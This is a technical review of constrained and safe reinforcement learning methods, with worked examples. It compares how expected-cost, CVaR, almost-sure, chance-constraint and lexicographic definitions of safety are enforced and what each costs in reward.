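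Real costs tend to cluster. If a robot touches an obstacle in each of the last 100 steps of an episode, its discounted cost from the start is about 0.0075, far below the limit of 2.5, even though the episode cost is four times the budget. If it instead makes 25 contacts in the first 25 steps and none afterwards, its discounted cost is about 22, nearly nine times the limit, even though the episode stays within the budget.

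Averaging over different states can undo much of this distortion. When Yang and colleagues update λ, they average over states from a replay buffer, which stores past steps from every part of an episode, instead of over starting states. A contact then raises the predicted cost of roughly the 100 steps before it, so in a 1,000-step episode the average is about a tenth of the episode cost. A limit of 2.5 on this average corresponds to the original budget of 25, and the robot with 100 late contacts exceeds it with an average of 10. Contacts near the very start still count for too little. Two algorithms with the same discount factor and limit can therefore enforce quite different requirements, depending on which states they average over.

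Averaging also gives little weight to rare situations. In *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this by limiting the expected future cost of every state and action that the policy can reach. In principle, this requires a separate multiplier for each state and action, but their algorithm instead uses a fixed formula in which the weight on cost grows with the estimated risk. They justify the formula by assuming that the limit is small, and the limit then drops out of the update. The resulting penalty rises with risk but is still averaged over the situations the policy visits, so a rare danger has little influence on each update.

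### What the policy observes

Some requirements depend on what has already happened in the episode. In the toy problem by Castellano and colleagues, each move left brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and the state looks the same at every choice. A policy that depends only on the state must go left with the same probability p each time, so it goes left six times in a row with probability p⁶. If total damage must almost surely stay within a budget of 5, p⁶ must be zero, so the only safe policy of this kind always goes right and earns nothing. A policy that also depends on the remaining budget can earn 5.

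Castellano and colleagues generalize this. For each state and action, they define a minimal budget, the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take that action and still guarantee staying within the limit. In the toy problem, it is 1 for left and 0 for right. A policy that chooses actions based on the state and the remaining budget is almost-surely safe exactly when it never takes an action whose minimal budget exceeds the remaining budget. Computing minimal budgets requires knowing which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are.

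Chance constraints raise the same difficulty. Suppose at most 5 per cent of episodes may exceed 5 units of damage. A policy that depends only on the state then needs p⁶ ≤ 0.05, so p can be at most 0.607 and the mean reward at most 0.607 / 0.393 = 1.54. A policy that also depends on the remaining budget can earn 5 with no overruns. If it uses the 5 per cent allowance to go left another 100 times in one episode out of twenty, its mean reward rises to 10.

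Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, let the policy use information about the trajectory so far. They prove that, once costs are rounded, the current state, the remaining budget and the time step are enough to compute the probability of an overrun. The calculation works backwards one step at a time. In the toy problem, going left uses one unit of budget. For a policy that goes left with probability 5/6, the probability of an overrun with k units left is therefore q(k) = (5/6) q(k − 1), where q is 1 once the budget is exceeded. Starting from k = 5, this gives (5/6)⁶, which matches the earlier figure of 33 per cent.

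Lu and Yi need the time step because they discount costs, so a late contact uses up less of the budget than an early one. Their stated requirement therefore limits the probability of a large discounted cost. The requirement they enforce is slightly stricter because they round the initial budget down and each cost up. It can rule out a policy that meets the stated requirement if the policy's discounted cost often falls just below the limit.

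### How Sauté RL approximates an almost-sure constraint

Sauté RL gives the policy one extra input, the fraction z of the budget that remains. It starts at 1, and after each step the wrapper around the environment updates it by

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t/d) / γ.

Sootla and colleagues set this discount factor to 1 for Sauté RL, so each contact subtracts 1/d from z. With a budget of d = 5, the fifth contact brings z to 0 and the sixth to −0.2. From then until the end of the episode, the wrapper replaces the robot's reward with a penalty of −n.

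If the penalty n were infinite, any policy with a positive probability of an overrun would have an infinitely bad expected return, so only almost-surely safe policies could have a finite return. Learning algorithms cannot work with infinite values, so Sauté RL uses a finite n. Sootla and colleagues prove that as n grows, the best achievable return approaches its value under an infinite penalty. This does not guarantee that the best policy for any particular finite n is safe.

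Suppose a shortcut brings 10 extra units of reward but sometimes breaks the budget with 20 steps left. With n = 200, each overrun reduces the reward by 4,000, so the shortcut is worthwhile if it goes wrong in fewer than one episode in 400. With n = 2,000, the threshold drops to one in 4,000. A larger penalty lowers the tolerated risk but never to zero.

Sootla and colleagues tested six values of n on a double pendulum with a budget of 40. The scores below are task costs with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

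| Penalty n | Mean task score | 95th percentile of episode cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 71.7 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 79.3 | 39.7 |
| 1,000 | 84.0 | 39.4 |
| 10,000 | 79.0 | 39.5 |
| 100,000 | 76.4 | 39.5 |

Even n = 0 discourages overruns here, because the agent loses the reward from the remaining steps. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but values of 10,000 and above increased it. Sootla and colleagues attribute this increase to numerical problems, since ordinary rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1. In theory, n should be as large as possible, but training works best with a moderate value. The percentiles in the table cannot confirm almost-sure safety for any n, because they leave out the worst 5 per cent of episodes.

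A second ablation experiment removed the remaining-budget input. The double pendulum policy then performed its task much worse and left a large part of its budget unused. Without information about how much budget remained, it had to be cautious everywhere. On a single-pendulum task, removing the input did little harm because every episode began near the same position, so the remaining budget at a given moment was similar across episodes. Sootla and colleagues conclude that researchers can easily overlook the effect of state augmentation because it depends on the task.

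Tetteh and Fleming tested a similar method with four combinations of budget and penalty on navigation tasks with many hazards. None of the combinations brought the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes within the budget of 25. An almost-surely safe policy would meet that limit by definition.

### When only one method sees the budget

The toy problem also shows what goes wrong when a comparison lets only one method observe the remaining budget. The table lists the best policy for each combination of requirement and observation, with a limit of 5 throughout.

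| Requirement | Policy sees only the state | Policy also sees the remaining budget |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Reward 5, overruns in 33% of episodes | Reward 5, overruns depend on which of several equally good policies the method finds |
| Almost-sure | Reward 0, no overruns | Reward 5, no overruns |

Comparing an ordinary Lagrangian method with Sauté RL means comparing the top left cell with the bottom right, so both the definition of safety and the policy's input change. Overruns fall from 33 per cent to zero with no loss of reward, but a researcher should not credit the stricter definition alone, which would have eliminated all the reward. The extra input alone would have made the safe policy available, but an expected-cost method would not favor it over other policies with the same mean reward and mean cost.

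In their main comparisons, Sootla and colleagues gave the remaining budget to Sauté RL but not to the Lagrangian methods or CPO, so differences in results could come from either the constraint or the budget information. They suggest testing state augmentation with expected-cost and CVaR constraints in future work, which would help to separate the two effects. Tetteh and Fleming likewise gave the remaining budget to only one of the four families of methods they tested.

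### How CVaR methods estimate the tail

Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC) is a Lagrangian method that replaces the mean cost with CVaR. To estimate it, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, learn the mean Q and variance V of the future cost for each state and action. They then assume that the cost has a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, for which

CVaR = Q + k√V, with k = φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)) / ε.

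Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The factor k is 0.80 at ε = 0.5, 1.75 at ε = 0.1 and 2.06 at ε = 0.05. In effect, the method limits the mean plus k standard deviations, whatever the shape of the actual distribution.

The delivery robot's episode cost has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 8.7. At ε = 0.05, the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of 20, but the true value is 30, so the policy would wrongly pass a budget of 25. The formula can also overestimate CVaR. Policy G costs 12 in 80 per cent of episodes and nothing in the rest, so its true CVaR is 12, but the formula gives 19.5.

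*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) uses the same approximation and defends it as practical, because the algorithm has to compute CVaR for every training example at every update and the Gaussian formula takes little computation. The paper also argues that the Gaussian's thin tail does little harm when losses are bounded, as they are when a collision has a fixed penalty. The delivery robot is a counterexample, since its cost never exceeds 60 and the formula still underestimates its tail by a third.

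Learning quantiles avoids assuming a shape for the cost distribution. In the second version of WCSAC, by Yang and colleagues, a neural network takes a state, an action and a fraction τ, and predicts the cost that a fraction τ of outcomes will not exceed. For τ = 0.9, the training loss penalizes underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates of the same size, which pushes the prediction towards the 90th percentile. The algorithm then averages the predictions for values of τ drawn between 1 − ε and 1. If the quantiles are accurate, this average is the correct CVaR even for discrete costs. CVaR-CPO also estimates the tail from quantiles, but updates the policy within a trust region, as CPO does.

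Learned quantiles also have errors, which matter more at strict tail levels (small ε). Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, prove that the error in CVaR is at most the root-mean-square error of the quantiles divided by √ε. This bound is about three times the quantile error at ε = 0.1 and ten times at ε = 0.01.

These methods would not enforce a CVaR constraint on whole episodes even with a perfect critic, because the critic computes CVaR separately for each state and action. Suppose nine deliveries in ten start in an empty corridor and have a cost of 0, while the tenth starts in a crowded ward and always has a cost of 100. Over all deliveries, the CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 100. Computed separately for each starting state, it is 0 for the corridor and 100 for the ward, with an average of 10 over deliveries. A method that holds this average to a budget of 25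 would accept the policy, even though the CVaR over all deliveries exceeds the budget.

Keswani and colleagues partly avoid this problem by updating λ from the CVaR of recent episode costs, although the policy still learns from the critic's estimates. The CVaR estimate is noisier when it uses fewer episodes. One of Tetteh and Fleming's variants used the last ten, so the worst tenth was a single episode and λ was updated from a very noisy estimate.

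WCSAC's policy also does not observe the cost accumulated so far. A robot that has already used 20 units of a budget of 25 faces the same limit on future cost as one that has used none. Sootla and colleagues cite earlier results showing that the best policy for a CVaR objective must depend on the accumulated cost.

### The checks applied to WCSAC

Most requirements cover only the final policy. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that only a few constrained methods, such as CPO, guarantee safety during learning, and that these handle only expected discounted cost. Sootla et al. and Yang et al. both say that their methods do not ensure safe training. The tested policy may also differ from the one the algorithm constrained. For example, Tetteh and Fleming removed the randomness from their trained policies before testing them.

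The last column below applies the six checks to the Gaussian version of WCSAC, as Yang and colleagues ran it on the PointGoal navigation task with a budget of 25 and ε = 0.5.

| Check | Question to ask | WCSAC on PointGoal |
|---|---|---|
| Cost signal | What adds cost, and how much? | 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction |
| Discounting | Which sum does the algorithm compare with which limit? | Future cost discounted at 0.99, against a limit of 2.5 |
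| Starting states | Which states does it average over? | States from the replay buffer, with a separate CVaR for each |
| Observation | Does the policy see the remaining budget or the cost so far? | No |
| Approximation | What stands in for the exact quantity? | Predicted mean plus 0.80 predicted standard deviations |
| Training | Does the requirement cover training? | No, only the final policy |

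The stated requirement is that the worst half of episodes have a mean cost of at most 25. The algorithm instead enforces a limit of 2.5 on the predicted mean plus 0.80 standard deviations of discounted future cost, averaged over stored states. On this task, Yang and colleagues found that the weight on cost settled at a small value, as it does when the algorithm's estimates are within its limit, but the trained policy still exceeded the budget in tests.

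## Methods that minimize the probability of failure

A method that follows the minimal-probability objective first finds p*, the lowest failure probability that any policy can reach, and then picks the policy with the highest reward among those that reach it. An experimenter can give a Lagrangian method and a CVaR method the same budget of 25, but this objective has no equivalent setting. The experimenter can define failure as an episode cost above 25, but that doesn't set how often the policy may exceed 25.

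The idea of minimizing the probability of failure is older than reinforcement learning. *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (Kirk, 2026) cites Roy's 1952 safety-first criterion, which selects the investment portfolio least likely to fall below a disaster threshold.

### The two stages at work

Teichteil-Königsbuch gives a small example from planning, where cost measures effort rather than harm, so minimizing cost corresponds to maximizing reward. The agent chooses among three first actions. Two of them lead to the goal with a probability of 95 per cent, at mean costs of 1.1 and 2.1. The third has only a 5 per cent probability of reaching the goal, but its first step has a cost of −1, which brings its mean cost down to −0.9. Minimizing mean cost therefore selects the action least likely to reach the goal. Under the two-stage rule, the agent discards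 that action and takes the one with the lower mean cost of the other two.

Versions of the rule differ in how they treat failed runs. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes one that counts only the costs of runs that reach the goal, and another that also counts the costs of a failed run until the goal becomes unreachable. This can change which policy is chosen. Suppose two policies both fail in 10 per cent of episodes. The first earns a reward of 10 in each successful episode and nothing in the others, while the second earns 9.5 in each successful episode and 20 before each failure. The first policy has the higher average reward if only successful episodes count (10 against 9.5), but the second does if all episodes count (10.55 against 9).

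### Which policies the rule admits

As in the five-policy example, the rule gives the same result as the almost-sure constraint when p* is zero, and it still selects a policy when every policy can fail.

How the two-stage rule compares with a chance constraint depends on p*. Suppose the chance constraint permits failure in 5 per cent of episodes. If p* is 0.1 per cent, the two-stage rule is far stricter and rejects even a policy that fails in 0.2 per cent of episodes. If p* is 8 per cent, no policy satisfies the chance constraint, but the two-stage rule still returns one that fails in 8 per cent of episodes. The rule returns a policy however dangerous the task is, so the user has to measure the failure rate and decide whether to attempt the task. The two definitions are sure to admit the same policies only when the permitted failure rate ε equals p*, which the experimenter doesn't know until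 the first stage is finished.

### The case from axioms

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman derive the rule from assumptions about preferences. They start from a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which says that a single number can represent someone's preferences between gambles exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
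- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third gamble into both sides, in the same proportion, does not change which side the person prefers.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called "Safety First". Under this axiom, any gamble with a positive chance of one particular outcome, such as a fatal crash, is worse than every gamble with no chance of it.

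This axiom contradicts continuity. Let A be a safe delivery worth 10, B a safe delivery worth 5, and C a crash. A mixture of A and C is worse than B if it has any chance of a crash, and better than B if it has none. No mixture is as good as B, so no single reward number can represent these preferences.

Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, the other three axioms still yield a utility, but it is a list of numbers. These lists are compared lexicographically, which means by their first entries, with each later entry used only to break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two entries are enough when there is a single intolerable outcome. A safe outcome has utility (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the crash has utility (−1, 0). The average of the first entry over episodes is minus the failure probability, so the agent compares failure probabilities first and considers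 reward only when they are equal.

Safety First only applies to choices between a risky option and a safe one. Independence extends it to two risky options. Suppose option X crashes with probability 2 per cent and option Y with probability 1 per cent. Both contain a 1 per cent chance of a crash, and independence lets us remove this shared part. The rest of X has a crash probability of 1/99, while the rest of Y is safe. Safety First therefore requires us to prefer Y, whatever rewards the options offer. Anyone who accepts independence and would never risk a crash for reward when a safe option exists must also give up any amount of reward to slightly reduce an unavoidable risk.

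The paper illustrates the rule with an agent that takes four steps through a small network of states. Each move out of a green, red or blue state has a 0.1 probability of an unsafe event, and the grey states give reward. From the green state, going right can earn more reward but going left is safer, so the best policy is to go left. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so the best policy is to go right for the larger reward. The agent needs to know both the probability of safety and the expected reward to act correctly.

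Shakerinava and colleagues also contrast these preferences with a CMDP, which violates independence as well as continuity. The best policy in a CMDP may have to randomize, and it may depend on how often episodes start in each state. Suppose the robot must average at most 5 steps of contact per delivery, and deliveries that start in an empty corridor involve none. If one delivery in ten starts in a crowded ward, the robot may average 50 steps of contact on those deliveries, but if half of them start there, it may average only 10. Under lexicographic preferences, what the robot should do in the ward doesn't depend on how often deliveries start elsewhere. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, under these preferences, a single deterministic policy is best from every starting state.

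That proof assumes that every entry of the utility is discounted. The failure probability in the two-entry utility is not, so the theorem does not directly cover the exact two-stage rule. This does not matter for episodes of fixed length if the agent observes the time step, because it can then work backwards from the last step and choose the lexicographically best action at each one.

### Giving up reward for tiny gains in safety

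Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, criticize the two-stage rule by proving that it can accept an arbitrarily large increase in cost for an arbitrarily small increase in the probability of success. In their example, a person wants to cross a river with a waterfall downstream. The person can walk some distance upstream and swim, or walk 10,000 metres to a perfectly safe bridge. Swimming from further upstream is less risky, but the rule always selects the bridge. It also chooses a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time at a cost of 1,000 over one that succeeds 89 per cent of the time at a cost of 1.

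This behaviour follows from the axioms, so anyone who finds it unreasonable but accepts independence has to reject Safety First. Many people reject it in practice by driving to work, which means accepting a small chance of death for an ordinary benefit. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that their objective suits only settings where safety and reward cannot be traded off, and that such settings may be less common in practice.

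Freire and Delgado instead propose an explicit trade-off between cost and the probability of success. They give each run a utility that falls with its cost but stays within a fixed range, and add a constant K if the run reaches the goal. With a range of 1 and K = 9, a policy with a lower probability of success can be preferred only if that probability is more than 9/10 of the other policy's. The 89 per cent policy could then be preferred for its lower cost. With K above 89, it never could be, whatever the costs. The best policy under this utility depends on the cost so far, so this approach needs state augmentation.

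A fixed penalty for failure is a simpler trade-off, but the size needed to reproduce the two-stage ranking depends on the problem. Freire and Delgado prove that for any two policies with different success probabilities, a large enough penalty favours the one more likely to succeed. But for any fixed penalty, there is a problem in which it favours the policy less likely to succeed. The penalty n in Sauté RL has the same limitation.

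### Allowing a tolerance

Another way to answer the objection is to keep the ranking but ignore small differences in safety. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) calls this allowance "slack". With a slack of 0.5 percentage points, for example, the rule would admit every policy whose failure probability is at most p* plus 0.5 points. This is a chance constraint whose limit depends on p*, so it always has a solution, but the designer again has to choose a number.

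The tolerance has to apply to each policy's gap from p*, because applying it to pairs of policies can produce a cycle. Suppose the tolerance is 0.5 percentage points, and three policies fail in 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 per cent of episodes and earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The second policy ranks above the first, and the third above the second, because in each pair the failure rates differ by less than the tolerance and the higher reward decides. But the first ranks above the third, because its failure rate is 0.8 points lower.

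*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) applies a tolerance τ to each action. In each state, the agent keeps the actions whose predicted safety is within τ of the best, then takes the one with the highest predicted reward. Small losses of safety can add up over an episode, and the paper's guarantee allows a total loss of up to τ/(1 − γ) once learning has converged. If a crash has a penalty of 1 and ends the episode, then with γ = 0.99 a tolerance of 0.01 permits a loss of 1, which is the largest possible, so the guarantee doesn't exclude any policy. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.01 requires a tolerance of 0.0001.

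### Failure rates too close to tell apart

Limited test data make some tolerance unavoidable. Suppose two policies fail in 1.00 and 1.01 per cent of episodes. The strict rule always prefers the first, but an experimenter has to detect the difference. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the number of episodes needed for each policy is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

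With failure probabilities p₁ = 0.0100 and p₂ = 0.0101, n is about 15.6 million episodes per policy. At 1,000 steps per episode, testing both policies would take more than 31 billion steps. Distinguishing a failure probability of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent takes only about 2,300 episodes per policy.

The same difficulty arises during training, when a learning method has to estimate the failure rates of many candidate policies. Without a tolerance, the method would choose between policies with nearly equal failure rates based on random error in the estimates. It would rarely use reward to choose, since two estimated rates are rarely identical. An experimenter can report that no tested policy was measurably safer than the chosen one, but cannot confirm from test episodes that the chosen policy reaches p* exactly.

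### When failure is certain in the end

The length of the run also affects whether the rule distinguishes between policies. A policy with a 0.1 per cent risk of failure at each step fails within 1,000 steps with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. At 0.2 per cent per step, the probability is 86 per cent, so the first policy is clearly better under the rule. After 10,000 steps both probabilities are above 99.99 per cent, and on an endless run both are 100 per cent, so the policies rank equally.

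On an endless run, both policies eventually fail, so they tie on safety. The second stage then chooses the one with more reward, even if it fails after 500 steps on average and the other after 1,000. If the second stage counts only the reward from runs that never fail, it has no runs to count and cannot choose between them.

The two policies' failure probabilities differ again when measured over a fixed horizon, such as one shift or one year of operation. They also differ under a discount factor, which replaces the probability of eventual failure with the probability of failure before a random deadline. With γ = 0.99, the discounted probabilities are 9 and 17 per cent. Lin and colleagues' measure, the rate at which the chance of survival shrinks, also distinguishes the two policies.

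Kirk proposes comparing policies by their probability of surviving one step, then two steps, and so on, and preferring the one with the higher probability at the first difference. This favours the policy with the 0.1 per cent risk, but it gives early steps absolute priority. A policy with a 0.10 per cent risk at the first step and none afterwards would rank below one with a 0.09 per cent risk at the first step and a 50 per cent risk at every later step. Reward also has no effect, because Kirk assigns a value of minus infinity to every policy that is certain to fail eventually.

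### What practical methods minimize

Planning algorithms that know the probability of every transition can apply the two-stage rule exactly. Teichteil-Königsbuch's algorithm does so when all costs are positive, and *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) covers the case where the second stage minimizes the expected length of the path to the goal. Reinforcement learning methods must learn from samples instead. RESPO, LexiSafe and the algorithms of Skalse and colleagues put safety ahead of reward, but they all minimize expected discounted cost rather than the probability of failure.

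RESPO comes closest to using the probability. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to estimate p, the probability that the agent will ever violate the constraint from its current state. The policy then minimizes

(−V + λV_c)(1 − p) + V_c p,

where V is expected reward and V_c is expected discounted cost. Where p is near zero, the method maximizes reward and pushes cost towards zero with the multiplier λ. Where p is near one, it only reduces cost. In between, it weighs reward against cost instead of ranking them.

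Ganai and colleagues define the safest policy as the one with the lowest V_c. If some policy never violates the constraint, this objective and the minimal-probability objective both select such a policy, because its V_c and its probability of failure are zero. Otherwise the two objectives can rank policies differently. A policy that violates the constraint for one step in 10 per cent of episodes has a mean cost of 0.1 before discounting, while a policy that violates it for 50 steps in 1 per cent of episodes has a mean cost of 0.5. The first policy is safer under RESPO's definition, although it fails ten times as often. The estimate p also includes a discount factor, so with γ = 0.99, p would be 0.37 for a violation that is certain to happen in 100 steps.

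Ganai and colleagues tested RESPO against seven safe learning methods on navigation, drone and locomotion tasks. In PointButton, a navigation task with moving obstacles, one competitor earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. In HalfCheetah, a running task, RESPO had no violations and the highest reward of the safe methods. A Lagrangian method with a cost limit of zero, which matches RESPO's target wherever a violation-free policy exists, had few violations but earned almost no reward. These results support RESPO as a way to keep cost low without losing all reward. The minimal-probability objective, however, concerns how many episodes contain a violation, which cannot be determined from these results except where there were no violations at all.

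Skalse and colleagues rank safety above reward more strictly. One family of their algorithms filters actions by predicted safety, as described above. The other improves safety until progress stops, then improves reward while keeping safety within a tolerance of the level reached. This second family uses a Lagrangian method that sets the safety limit during training, so the user does not need to know in advance how safe a policy can be. A designer can make both families minimize the probability of failure by giving a penalty of 1 at the first failure, ending the episode there and removing the discount. For the first family, the convergence proof covers this setup if every policy eventually ends the episode.

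Skalse and colleagues compared three of their algorithms with three constrained methods in simulation, with ten training runs of each algorithm per task. The results varied by task:

- In CartSafe, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and pays a cost for leaving a safe region, all three lexicographic algorithms learned quite safe policies. LDQN, from the first family, earned the most reward of the safe methods, while LA2C and LPPO, from the second, earned the least because they minimized cost more aggressively.
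- In GridNav, a grid with unsafe squares where random pushes move the agent, LDQN was the safest method but earned no reward. LA2C and LPPO were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned the most reward.
- In a task where a car crosses a busy intersection, every method had about as many collisions as an agent that acted at random, though all of them increased their reward.

Skalse and colleagues describe the intersection result as failing gracefully, because the algorithms still improved the second objective. For a user who puts safety first, it is a serious failure, because the car learned to reach its destination without learning to avoid collisions, and the method would not have alerted the user.

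*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) learns from a fixed dataset without further trials. Training alternates at every update between a phase that reduces expected cost and one that increases reward subject to a cost budget. Because the reward phase admits any policy within the budget, LexiSafe solves an expected-cost problem rather than the lexicographic one its name suggests. It also has to stay close to the behaviour in the dataset, so even the cost phase searches only among similar policies for the lowest cost.

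Yang, Liu and colleagues trained LexiSafe with five seeds per task and tested it on 250 episodes. The table compares it with two other offline methods: FISOR, which uses hard constraints, and LSPC-O, which trains separate models for safety and reward. The table gives cost as a fraction of the budget and reward on a normalized scale.

| Method | Safety Gym: reward | Safety Gym: cost | Bullet Safety Gym: reward | Bullet Safety Gym: cost |
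|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

Yang, Liu and colleagues count every cost below 1 as equally safe and rank LexiSafe first for its reward. Ranking strictly by mean cost would reverse the order in both sets of tasks. On one running task, FISOR had a reward of 0.89 and no recorded cost, while LexiSafe had a reward of 0.97 and used 69 per cent of its cost budget.

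A second version of LexiSafe ranks several costs. In a driving simulator, it reduced crashes first, then speeding, and then increased reward. When the ranking of the two costs was reversed, it reduced speeding before crashes. An ordinary method that subtracted both costs from reward with fixed weights produced no satisfactory policy at any of the weights tested. But LexiSafe also adjusts its weights during training, so the comparison does not show how much of its advantage comes from ranking the costs and how much from adjusting the weights.

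## How much reward each stricter definition costs

A stricter definition of safe leaves fewer policies to choose from, so the highest reward within reach either falls or stays the same. In the five-policy example, it falls from 11 under the expected-cost constraint to 8 under the CVaR constraint and 6 under the almost-sure constraint. Experiments with trained policies rarely show this price on its own, because a method can be more cautious than its definition requires. A method may give up reward for four reasons:

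- The definition itself rules out policies with higher reward.
- The method enforces a simpler but stricter inequality in place of the definition, which rejects some policies that the definition would admit.
- The optimizer stops short of the limit and leaves part of the permitted cost unused.
- The method estimates cost from a limited number of episodes and overestimates the risk.

Only the first of these losses comes from the definition. Better inequalities, optimizers or estimates could recover the rest. Errors in optimization and estimation can also increase reward by letting the policy break its limit.

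### Three ways to guarantee a chance constraint

The probability of an overrun is hard to optimize, so researchers often instead enforce an inequality that guarantees the chance constraint. Three standard inequalities do this, and each requires different information about the cost.

Markov's inequality bounds the probability of exceeding the budget d using only the mean cost E[C]. Cost is never negative, so if a fraction p of episodes have a cost above d, the mean is at least pd. The probability of exceeding the budget is therefore at most E[C]/d, and a mean of at most εd guarantees the chance constraint. With a budget of 150 and ε = 2 per cent, the mean may be at most 3. A policy with a cost of 100 in every episode never exceeds the budget, but its mean is about 33 times this limit.

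The union bound applies when failure means entering an unsafe state at any step. As in the map of definitions by Wachi and colleagues, the probability of any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping that number at or below ε guarantees the chance constraint. Compared with the chance constraint, this stricter limit loses more reward the longer failures last, and it loses none if the first unsafe step ends the episode.

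Cantelli's inequality uses the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. Suppose μ is below d, and take any t ≥ 0. Whenever C is at least d, (C − μ + t)² is at least (d − μ + t)². The mean of (C − μ + t)² is σ² + t², so by Markov's inequality

P(C ≥ d) ≤ (σ² + t²) / (d − μ + t)².

The right side is smallest at t = σ²/(d − μ), which gives

P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²).

Requiring the right side to be at most ε and rearranging gives the condition

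μ + √(1/ε − 1) σ ≤ d.

The mean cost must therefore be at least √(1/ε − 1) standard deviations below the budget. The table compares this margin with the one that would be enough if costs were Gaussian.

| Permitted overruns ε | Cantelli margin, in standard deviations | Gaussian margin, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.00 | 1.28 |
| 5% | 4.36 | 1.64 |
| 2% | 7.00 | 2.05 |
| 1% | 9.95 | 2.33 |
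| 0.1% | 31.6 | 3.09 |

With a budget of 150, a standard deviation of 10 and ε = 2 per cent, Cantelli's condition allows a mean cost of at most 80, while a Gaussian cost could meet the same limit with a mean of 129.5. Cantelli's condition uses only the mean and standard deviation, so it has to allow for distributions that need the full margin. For example, a cost of μ + 7σ in 2 per cent of episodes and μ − σ/7 in the rest has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it reaches a budget of μ + 7σ in exactly 2 per cent of episodes.

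The next table applies the conditions to the five-policy example, with a budget of 10 and ε = 5 per cent. Every policy that meets at least one of these conditions overruns the budget in at most 5 per cent of episodes.

| Condition enforced | Admitted policies | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint itself | A, E, B, F | 12 |
| CVaR at most 10 | A, E | 8 |
| Cantelli: mean + 4.36 standard deviations at most 10 | A | 6 |
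| Markov: mean at most 0.5 | None | – |

A designer who needs to satisfy only the chance constraint loses 4 units of reward by enforcing CVaR and 6 by enforcing Cantelli's condition. Policy E overruns in only 1 per cent of episodes, but it fails Cantelli's condition because its mean plus 4.36 standard deviations is 11.1.

CVaR is never stricter than Markov's or Cantelli's condition. Setting ν = 0 in the CVaR formula gives E[C]/ε, which is at most d whenever Markov's condition holds. Tangri and Calliess cite a similar result for Cantelli's condition, which is equivalent to a CVaR constraint on the worst distribution with the given mean and standard deviation. Neither Markov's condition nor Cantelli's implies the other. Policy A meets only Cantelli's, while a policy with a cost of 50 in 1 per cent of episodes and zero in the rest meets only Markov's.

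### The price of a per-step limit

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* gives an upper limit on the reward lost to the union bound. For episodes of H steps, the proof places the chance constraint between two limits on the expected number of unsafe steps. The strict limit is ε, from the union bound. The loose limit is εH, because at most a fraction ε of episodes fail and each has at most H unsafe steps. The best reward under the chance constraint therefore lies between the best rewards under these two limits, which differ by at most

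λ ε (H − 1).

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier at the strict limit, roughly the reward gained per extra unsafe step permitted. With 200-step episodes and ε = 5 per cent, the loss is at most 1 if λ is 0.1 and at most 100 if λ is 10. The proof assumes that the policy class can represent every policy. In the paper's navigation experiments with a policy class that suited the task, the bound shrank as the required safety approached 100 per cent. It did not shrink noticeably in a variant with longer episodes and a cruder policy class.

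*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies the same conversion to a humanoid robot and a small drone. The researchers first tried the chance constraint directly, but it tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was sparse. They then gave each unsafe step a cost of 1 − ε/H and each safe step a cost of −ε/H. Without discounting, the expected total cost is at most zero exactly when the expected number of unsafe steps is at most ε. In practice, they used a smoothed version that also penalizes states near the edge of the safe set.

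They also discounted the costs because this improved training, which weakens the guarantee. A late unsafe step then counts for less, and in the worst case every violation falls on the last step. The guaranteed limit on the failure probability rises from ε to κε, where

κ = (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ^−(H−1)) / H.

The experiments used γ = 0.99. The humanoid's episodes last 500 steps, so κ is about 30, and a target of 10 per cent only guarantees a failure probability of at most 300 per cent. The drone's episodes last 1,000 steps, so κ is about 2,300, and its target of 5 per cent gives an even looser bound. Both bounds exceed 100 per cent, so neither rules anything out. The paper describes a correction that restores the guarantee by making the limit κ times stricter. The drone's corrected limit would permit about one unsafe step in 46,000 episodes if violations fell evenly across the episode.

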